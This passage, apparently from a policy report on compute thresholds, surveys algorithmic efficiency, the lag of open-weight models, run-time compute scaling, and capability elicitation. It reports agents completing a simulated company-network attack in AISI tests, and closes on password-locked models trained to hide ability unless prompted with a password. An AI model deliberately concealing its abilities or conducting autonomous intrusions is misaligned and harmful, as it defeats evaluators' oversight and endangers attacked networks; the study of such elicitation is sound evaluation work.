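All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this. They removed improvements made since 2017 from a small Transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the step from LSTM to Transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. By comparison, the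 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implied a total reduction by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale. Suppose the amount by which loss exceeds the minimum that no model can beat falls as C^(−α) for the LSTM and as C^(−β) for the Transformer, with β larger than α. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, the Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(α/β), so its advantage, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, grows as C^(1 − α/β). If α/β were 0.8, the advantage would grow as C^0.2, and 100,000 times more compute would make it ten times larger. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage was a factor of 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one.

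At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for a notable 2023 model, extending these curves suggests that the change of design cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing the compute budget between model size and data as Chinchilla did cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total reduction to a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 per year. At 10^16 FLOP, the total could be only a factor of about 20 over the whole decade, less than the gain from cheaper chips.

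This makes the yearly rate depend on the baseline model. A series of ever larger Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token can show fast growth in efficiency or none, even if nobody invents anything new along the way. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each size. They are about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every size, so the growth against that baseline is zero.

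If this is right, big developers have gained far more from algorithmic progress than small ones, and the compute needed for a given ability falls more slowly than threefold a year for people who train with little compute. But the study extrapolates a long way from its experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. The LSTM might also have done better with more careful tuning. The study stops in 2023 and omits distillation, which helps small developers most.

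### From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP

If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is C₀/g^t. Setting this equal to a target C₁ and solving for t gives:

t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(g)

For a fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP the numerator is ln(100), or 4.6.

| Yearly fall | Basis | Halving time | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues, pre-training | 11 months | 6.2 |
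| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024, pre-training | 8 months | 4.2 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025, leading models | 5 months | 2.6 |
| 16 times | MIRI, catching up, median | 3 months | 1.7 |
| 60 times | MIRI, catching up, weighted mean | 2 months | 1.1 |

Disagreement over the highest rates affects the wait less than disagreement over the lowest. Raising the rate from 16 to 60 times a year shortens the wait by about six months, while raising it from 2.1 to 3 shortens it by two years. The range that Ho and colleagues gave in 2025 goes as low as a factor of 1, which would mean the compute needed never falls.

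The cost in dollars falls faster than the compute, because chips also improve. If price-performance doubles every two years, the cost falls by a factor of 1.4g a year. When g is 3, the cost falls a hundredfold in 3.2 years, while the compute takes 4.2 years. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, that is a fall from $70 million to $700,000.

C₀ can overstate the compute an ability requires, because a developer may use far more than necessary, as with Grok 3. Most of the first year's fall then comes from eliminating that waste. The rate g may also change. But at any plausible rate above 1, more capable models fall below a legal threshold fixed in FLOP each year, and the same happens under a treaty that caps training compute unless the cap is lowered.

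### How far behind are open-weight models?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people need no training compute to obtain its abilities, only the hardware to run it. The time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model of equal ability is therefore a more direct measure of how quickly abilities spread than the fall in training compute.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index of ability. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber tasks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.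 Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* for October 2026 puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber ability. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has started to widen.

These figures probably understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because outside companies host the open-weight models for private tests and sometimes run them less well than the developers do. A model can also be only a few months behind and still score much lower than the best closed model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only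 3.4 months, with a score of 51, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

The same gap appears on hard cyber tasks. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, it did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A student model trained on a teacher model's answers learns mainly what those answers contain, so if the teacher refuses to write exploits, the student has little to copy.

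Models that run on consumer hardware lag further behind, since they are the smaller open-weight models. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model takes 36 gigabytes when stored at four bits per parameter, a common form of compression. That is too much for a gaming graphics card with 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. The company's 30-billion-parameter model, which overtook it seven and a half months later, takes 15 gigabytes at the same compression. The older model was already behind the best closed models of its day, so the full delay from the frontier to a home computer was longer than seven and a half months.

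Companies that match the leaders within four months are probably training on a scale not far below theirs. Even if the compute needed falls by a factor of 60 a year, it falls only about fourfold in four months, and at a factor of 6 a year it does not quite halve. A small group could not train such a model from scratch, but it can download the finished model.

### Who meets a danger first

Pilz and colleagues argue that falling compute requirements have two effects at once. The "access effect" lets more people reach a given ability. The "performance effect" lets everyone get more from the same budget, including those with the largest budgets. If a model gains a dangerous ability at a certain level of performance, the biggest spenders reach that level first as methods improve, then companies with moderate budgets, and finally individuals. By the time individuals reach it, the biggest spenders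 have stronger models.

The leaders therefore have what Pilz and colleagues call a "critical period", in which they know about a danger that few others can yet create. They can warn governments and use their stronger models for defence, for example to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. Their lead is widening because they have raised their spending much faster than others and increasingly keep their algorithmic advances secret. If efficiency gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, that widens the lead further.

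The argument depends on the leader keeping a meaningful advantage. On some tasks, performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger compute budget now gives little advantage. Pilz and colleagues also warn that some fields may favour the attacker however good the defender's model is. For example, a very capable protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

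Whether a few months are enough depends on what defenders have to do. The developer first has to discover the ability, which may come to light only after release if testing isn't rigorous, and then somebody has to prepare a defence and put it into use. In cybersecurity this can be quick, because a software company can fix a flaw and send out the update within days. Four to seven months may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but it is very little for a hospital or factory with old equipment that operators are reluctant to switch off. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warns that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

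Preparing for biological threats is harder. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which require laws, inspectors and cooperation between countries. Governments rarely manage that in a year, let alone in seven months, so the critical period is useful here mainly if preparations began before any model had the ability.

Developers can lengthen the period by giving defenders a model before anyone else, because the measured lags run from one public release to another. Until the public release, imitators also have no outputs to distil, which may slow them down. The period ends at once if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

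A pause by the leading developers gains less time than it seems to. Pilz and colleagues note that the access effect continues during the pause, so more and more groups become able to build the model that the leaders declined to build. If the compute needed falls 6-fold each year, it would be 36 times lower after a two-year pause. The fall might be slower if the pause also stopped the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that a University of Chicago team found, from a literature review and small experiments, that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important past algorithmic advances.

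## How much does computation at run time add?

A developer sets a model's training compute once, but whoever runs the model decides how much compute to spend on each task. The same model can give a one-line answer in a second or work on a single problem for days. A given amount of training compute therefore corresponds to a range of abilities, whose width depends heavily on the task.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts, more copies

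The simplest way to use more compute is to have the model write more before it answers. The model predicts each token from the text before it, including what it has already written, so it can record intermediate results, detect a mistake and try another approach. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model makes many independent attempts at the same problem, which requires a way to choose among them. A program might test every answer and keep one that works, or take the most common answer.

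Agents use long sequential runs to act as well as to reason. An agent runs a command, reads the output, decides what to do next, and may repeat this hundreds of times. When the record of its work grows too long to read at once, the scaffold can replace the older part with a summary so the agent can continue.

An operator can also run many copies of a system on different tasks. This does not help any one copy solve a harder problem, but doubling the number of copies can double the output, as in a worked example in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. This applies to work that divides into separate tasks, such as attacking a thousand companies. A project in which each step depends on the previous one gains much less.

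### What a run costs

A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token at inference. Suppose a model has 10^11 parameters and an agent uses 10^8 tokens, the largest budget AISI allows in its simulated network attacks. The run takes 2 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about two days on one A100 at 40% of its rated speed. Running 1,200 such agents, roughly the number that the research non-profit METR counted in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026, takes 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 4,000 times as much.

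The rule leaves out the compute needed to relate each new token to earlier text, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give as 2 × (layers) × (attention width) × (length of the text). With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 100,000 tokens of text, this is 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP per new token, which raises the total by about two thirds. However, AISI's budgets count input as well as output, and an agent typically resends its history at every step. A provider that stores its earlier calculations need not repeat them, so the actual compute may be well below 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Neither correction comes close to closing the 4,000-fold gap.

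### How many copies one cluster can run

A cluster that performs 10^26 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, averages 1.16 × 10^19 FLOP/s. One copy of the assumed model, generating 100 tokens a second, needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The cluster could therefore run about 580,000 copies at once, or complete 50,000 runs a day at 10^8 tokens each.

This depends on how the developer divided the training compute. If training takes T seconds and each copy generates r tokens a second, then:

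copies = (6ND/T) / (2Nr) = 3D/(Tr)

The number of parameters cancels out, so the number of copies a developer can run depends on the amount of training data, D. Using 10^26 FLOP to train a model with 10^11 active parameters takes about 170 trillion tokens, more than eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. A developer who used the same compute for ten times the parameters and a tenth of the data could run only 58,000 copies.

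The calculation also assumes that chips perform as many operations per second at inference as in training, which they rarely do. To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the parameters from memory, and chips that share a large model have to exchange results. Operators reduce the waste by processing many requests together, but long histories take up memory and limit how many requests fit. In November 2026 Epoch AI began comparing inference hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. If inference were a tenth as efficient as training, the cluster would still run 58,000 copies of the first model.

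That many copies are dangerous even if none outperforms a skilled person. A criminal group has few experts, and they cannot work around the clock. Tens of thousands of copies could probe as many networks at the same time, and testing one agent on one network does not measure that danger. The capacity to run agents is also growing faster than compute capacity. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives growth of 4.6 times in a year for the former and 2.6 times for the latter.

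However, a developer has to divide the same chips between running more copies and giving each copy more compute. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if the best performance requires more run-time compute per copy, a developer can run fewer copies of each new model. The first systems to match human ability might then be very expensive to run and few in number.

### A simulated attack on a company network

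AISI's best evidence on the effect of large token budgets comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

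AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. All of these models would have failed at the 2.5 million token cap that AISI uses on its shorter cyber tasks to compare models over time. Results also depended on the model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared five models on the range. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, stopped making progress well short of the end, while three others were still improving at 100 million tokens. The newer Mythos Preview also levelled off, but at a high average.

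The network was an easy target because it was small, nobody defended it, the agents started with access, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI says it can't tell from this whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI measured the shorter tasks by how long they take a human, and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the token limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, increased this length about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. In AISI's May description of the task set, the longest task took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. For another recent model, the same increase in tokens raised the length sixfold, from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

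AISI also found that tasks that take humans longer need more tokens, even in the successful runs that used the fewest. It estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These round figures rise faster with task length than the power law AISI fitted to its data, which has an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so they are accurate only to about an order of magnitude. For the model assumed above, a billion tokens require 2 × 10^20 FLOP, 500,000 times less than training it.

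### Sixty-eight open problems

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Five models had one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four solved none.

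Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups, and brought the total to five solutions. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Spending eleven times as much therefore produced two and a half times as many solutions, and the average cost per solution rose from about $10,000 to $44,000.

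No successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Much of the money went on failures, including 172 completed attempts at 56 conjectures that Astra did not solve. Repeated attempts helped with three conjectures, which Astra solved in one attempt out of three or two out of four. They were unnecessary for two others, one of which Astra solved in all six attempts and the other in all four.

The set-ups and the number of attempts varied, so this was not a controlled experiment on spending. An accident in the original run gives a cleaner comparison. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers calculated its spending at an older model's lower prices, and the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. With that larger budget, Astra solved a third conjecture for $405, but the official score excludes it. Nearly doubling the budget therefore raised the number of conjectures solved from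 two to three.

The scores may understate mathematical ability, because a model has to formalise its argument as well as find it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, compared with the earlier five. Many of the 17 solutions came in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. A stronger model, more compute or both may explain the difference.

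### Why checkable answers matter

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three hundred give 95%. But somebody has to recognise the right answer. A person who picks one of the three hundred at random still has a 1% chance of being right. Choosing the most common answer helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

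Checking also helps within a single long run. If each of ten steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds 11% of the time. If the agent can tell when a step has failed and try it once more, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the sequence 66%.

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity to measure the effect of larger token budgets. The last column below rescales their average gains to show the gain from a tenfold increase in tokens, assuming that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the budget.

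| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
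| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench is small mainly because its usual budget is already close to the larger one. HealthBench scores barely changed with 625 times the tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

Feedback partly explains why extra computation helps more on some benchmarks than others. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 25 points when they received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9 when they did not. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Feedback is not the whole explanation, because scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose little even though it has automatic tests. Most of the unsolved runs there ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer.

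Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath when McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget into ten short attempts instead of using it all on one long attempt. Newer models generally gain less from splitting because they make better use of a long run.

Whether run-time compute makes a model more dangerous depends on the kind of harm. Software that exploits a flaw either works or doesn't, and an attacker with a copy of the target program can test it privately as often as they like. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. In biology, testing requires laboratory work, which can take days or weeks however many tokens the model spent on the plan. A larger token budget should therefore help most with finding software flaws and least with projects that depend on slow physical trials.

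### Exchanging training compute for run-time compute

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, examined several techniques that let a developer use less compute in training by using more at run time, or the reverse. As a rule of thumb, they estimate that each technique can cut training compute about tenfold if run-time compute rises by somewhat more than tenfold, though the rate varies a good deal between techniques and tasks. Where a program can easily check answers and failures matter little, they think a developer can usefully increase run-time compute up to a million times.

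MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* interprets the rule as meaning that a tenfold cut in training compute requires 10 to 100 times more run-time compute. Ten times the run-time compute is therefore equivalent to between three and ten times the training compute. In MIRI's comparison of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. The models trained with less compute therefore needed 14 times as many tokens, although MIRI's text gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. The increase in run-time compute is probably smaller, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and so uses less compute per token. If parameters and data shrank by the same factor, each token would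 take about a third as much compute, and run-time compute would rise only four- or fivefold.

Run-time compute can replace training compute only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI. Beyond that range, each further reduction in training compute requires more and more compute at run time. The four models that solved no Erdős conjecture for $300 each may have been outside that range, or may just have needed a larger budget.

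Whether it is worthwhile to train with less compute and use more at run time depends on how often the model will be used. Cutting training from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP saves 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If a task takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP on the larger model and 10 to 100 times as much on the smaller one, the saving covers the extra compute for roughly 45,000 to 500,000 tasks. A company with millions of customers will therefore do better to train more, while a group that wants one attack to succeed has good reason to train less, or to download a model and use its whole budget to run it.

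### Limiting training and counting chips

The thresholds now in law do not count run-time compute, so they miss any ability it adds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) accepts such thresholds as a first filter but argues that they cannot govern what happens once a model exists. In its hypothetical example, an ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons longer or samples many answers. At the exchange rate above, cutting training compute a hundredfold would take 100 to 10,000 times more compute at run time, though the exchange may not hold for a cut that large. If it does, a task that took 2 × 10^19 FLOP would take between 2 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^23, still far less than the training compute saved.

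Defenders of compute rules can reply that running a model takes chips, which governments can count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the general case for regulating compute, which is that large computations need visible buildings that use a lot of power, sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips, and operations can be added up. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, but chips that securely count their own operations do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and 4 more years to spread.

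The reply is strongest against large numbers of copies. Running 580,000 of them takes the same cluster as the 10^26 training run, and anyone able to find the cluster during training can find it afterwards. The reply is much weaker against small operations, because many ordinary businesses have enough hardware to run them. Sixteen H100s at 40% of their rated speed could keep about 300 copies of the assumed model running, or complete all 1,200 runs of 10^8 tokens in six weeks.

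Cloud providers could watch for smaller operations, but they would have to pick out harmful work from huge numbers of short requests, and closer monitoring intrudes on customers' privacy. They also can't see what an open-weight model does on someone's own machines. A limit on chips can prevent someone from running hundreds of thousands of copies of a dangerous model, but no workable limit would prevent a single 100-million-token run, which needs only a couple of A100 chip-days.

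## How much hidden ability can prompting, tools and fine-tuning draw out?

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, provided that the model had not seen the answers in training and the tester did not give them away. A model may fail a problem it could solve because the prompt was poor, it lacked a tool, it ran out of tokens, or its safety training made it refuse. The user's apparent identity can also matter. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some language models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated.

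Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get the model to exhibit it, and a prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the ability. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional translator would is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. One successful prompt shows that a model possesses an ability, but a tester could show that it doesn't only by ruling out every reasonable prompt, and there is no list of these to work through.

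Repeating a test does not show how a model would perform with a different prompt or different tools. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%, but only with the prompt and tools used in the test.

Elicitation is the attempt to raise the lower bound that a test sets on a model's ability. AISI lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage a model to plan or break up a task, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and scaffolds. AISI also points out that a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so the test misses the abilities at the top of the range. McFadyen and colleagues compare testing a model once on a small budget to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. They describe even their own results, from much larger budgets, as a lower bound,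 because they used only simple techniques and did not tailor them to each test. One developer, in a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

### Enhancements measured in training compute

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of an enhancement, such as a tool or a better prompt. If a model without the enhancement would need compute C′ to reach the same score, then:

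compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

Their estimate for Toolformer shows how this works. Its developers took a small language model, GPT-J, and fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Training GPT-J had taken 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the fine-tuning took about 10^19, less than a thousandth as much. Toolformer then beat GPT-3 at factual questions, arithmetic and questions about dates. Training GPT-3 had taken 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20 times as much as GPT-J, so the gain on those tasks was at least 20. On another set of questions the gain was at least 7, and in translation there was hardly any, although Toolformer had a translation system to use.

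The figure of 20 may be too high. The definition assumes that developers divide compute well between model size and data, but GPT-3's developers did not. They trained its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla used 20 per parameter. A model with a better balance could have matched GPT-3 with less compute, which would make the gain smaller.

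The table gives one or two examples of each type of enhancement. The costs are for compute only and leave out the researchers' time.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Run-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
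| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
| Choosing a solution | A trained checker rates 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better fine-tuning data | Carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

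Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Training compute is growing fourfold a year, so it takes about 14 months to grow by a factor of 5 and about 26 months to grow by a factor of 20. With a gain of 20, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, could perform one particular task as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

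Many more people can afford to enhance a model than to train one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, which would be under $500,000 for GPT-4, and sometimes less than 0.01%, or under $5,000.

These numbers are rough and describe older models. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, took their data from other papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. They found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in more recent models, and they didn't know how large the gain would be from combining several enhancements. Most gains were narrow. A model that learns to use a calculator, for example, gets better at arithmetic and little else. Some gains couldn't be expressed as extra training compute. One scaffold let GPT-4 play Minecraft, which a language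 model can't do on its own, however much compute is used to train it.

The largest gain in the survey, over 3,900, came from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The same training produced no gain on many other language tasks. A raw language model only continues a text, so it may respond to an instruction with more instructions. Most of InstructGPT's gain probably reflects how unsuited the raw model was to taking requests, and a developer can correct that only once.

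### What is left after good post-training

METR (2024) measured how much prompting, tools and fine-tuning improved GPT-4's performance on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, ranging from fixing servers to estimating unknown quantities. Raw GPT-4 completed 5% of them. OpenAI's June 2023 version, with the same simple scaffold, completed 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Two well-known open-source agents did worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so a tester can easily underestimate a model's ability by accident.

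The experiment may exaggerate the first gain, because METR favoured tasks on which its agents had some success and spent only a day or two getting the best out of the raw model. It may also understate how much improvement remained possible, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's limited service and did not choose tasks for their danger. OpenAI had presumably optimised its model for ordinary work, so there may have been more room for improvement in harmful work.

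Commercial scaffolds have become far more elaborate since then, and METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether METR's own scaffolds were now holding models back. It compared time horizons, the length of task (measured by how long humans take) that a model completes half the time. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of random resamples of the results, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result. The commercial tools may have shown no advantage partly because people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was present.

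By contrast, a preregistered experiment, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), found that the strongest of three Anthropic models gained the most from a structured scaffold on harder tasks. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. He tested five models with three scaffolds on tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points, or 14 if runs that hit a software fault count as failures. For GPT-5.5 the difference was 6 points.

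The 28 points can't all be credited to the scaffold's design. The scaffold that did worst with Opus also had a web browser in place of a search tool. All the models ran with their reasoning switched off, so a scaffold that made them plan may have restored something they would normally do unaided. Still, the two results are compatible. METR's tasks resemble the software work that developers train for heavily, where a new scaffold adds little. It probably adds more where a developer has made less effort. That is a concern for dangerous abilities, which developers have little commercial reason to improve and often train their models not to show.

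Starace also cites a comparison of 33 scaffolds in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the ranking of models stable. A stable ranking helps identify the strongest model, but it doesn't help with a rule that applies at a fixed score.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so a score of 60% does not mean that the model finished 60% of the games.

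OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew beyond 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game afresh every turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries (compaction). The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

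OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the benchmark's organisers soon found a similar effect. On the day that GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave it 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The two headline scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap remains when the effort is the same:

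| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Extra run-time compute cannot explain the difference, because the better harness used less. When both harnesses solved a game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

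ARC Prize concluded that the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to pass under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports results from both and does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

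The adapter score is more relevant for judging danger, because OpenAI recommends the same settings to its customers and somebody who wants to do harm will use whatever works best. If a safeguard applied at a score of 80%, the choice of harness would have decided whether Astra needed it. Comparing scores from different harnesses also overstates progress between models. Many reports, including one by The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Of that 92-point gap, 55 points remain when both models use the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from the change of harness.

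The gap may be unusually large because these games reward memory over many moves, which the Standard harness restricts. A harness could limit performance much less on a test of short, separate questions.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

A tester who improves a model's score from 60% to 70% doesn't know whether it could have reached 75% or 100%. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by creating models whose hidden ability they knew. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The model's score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover, and they then tried to recover it without using the password.

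On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because its answers are single letters, which contain far less information than a worked solution. Training on examples from one subject usually recovered performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

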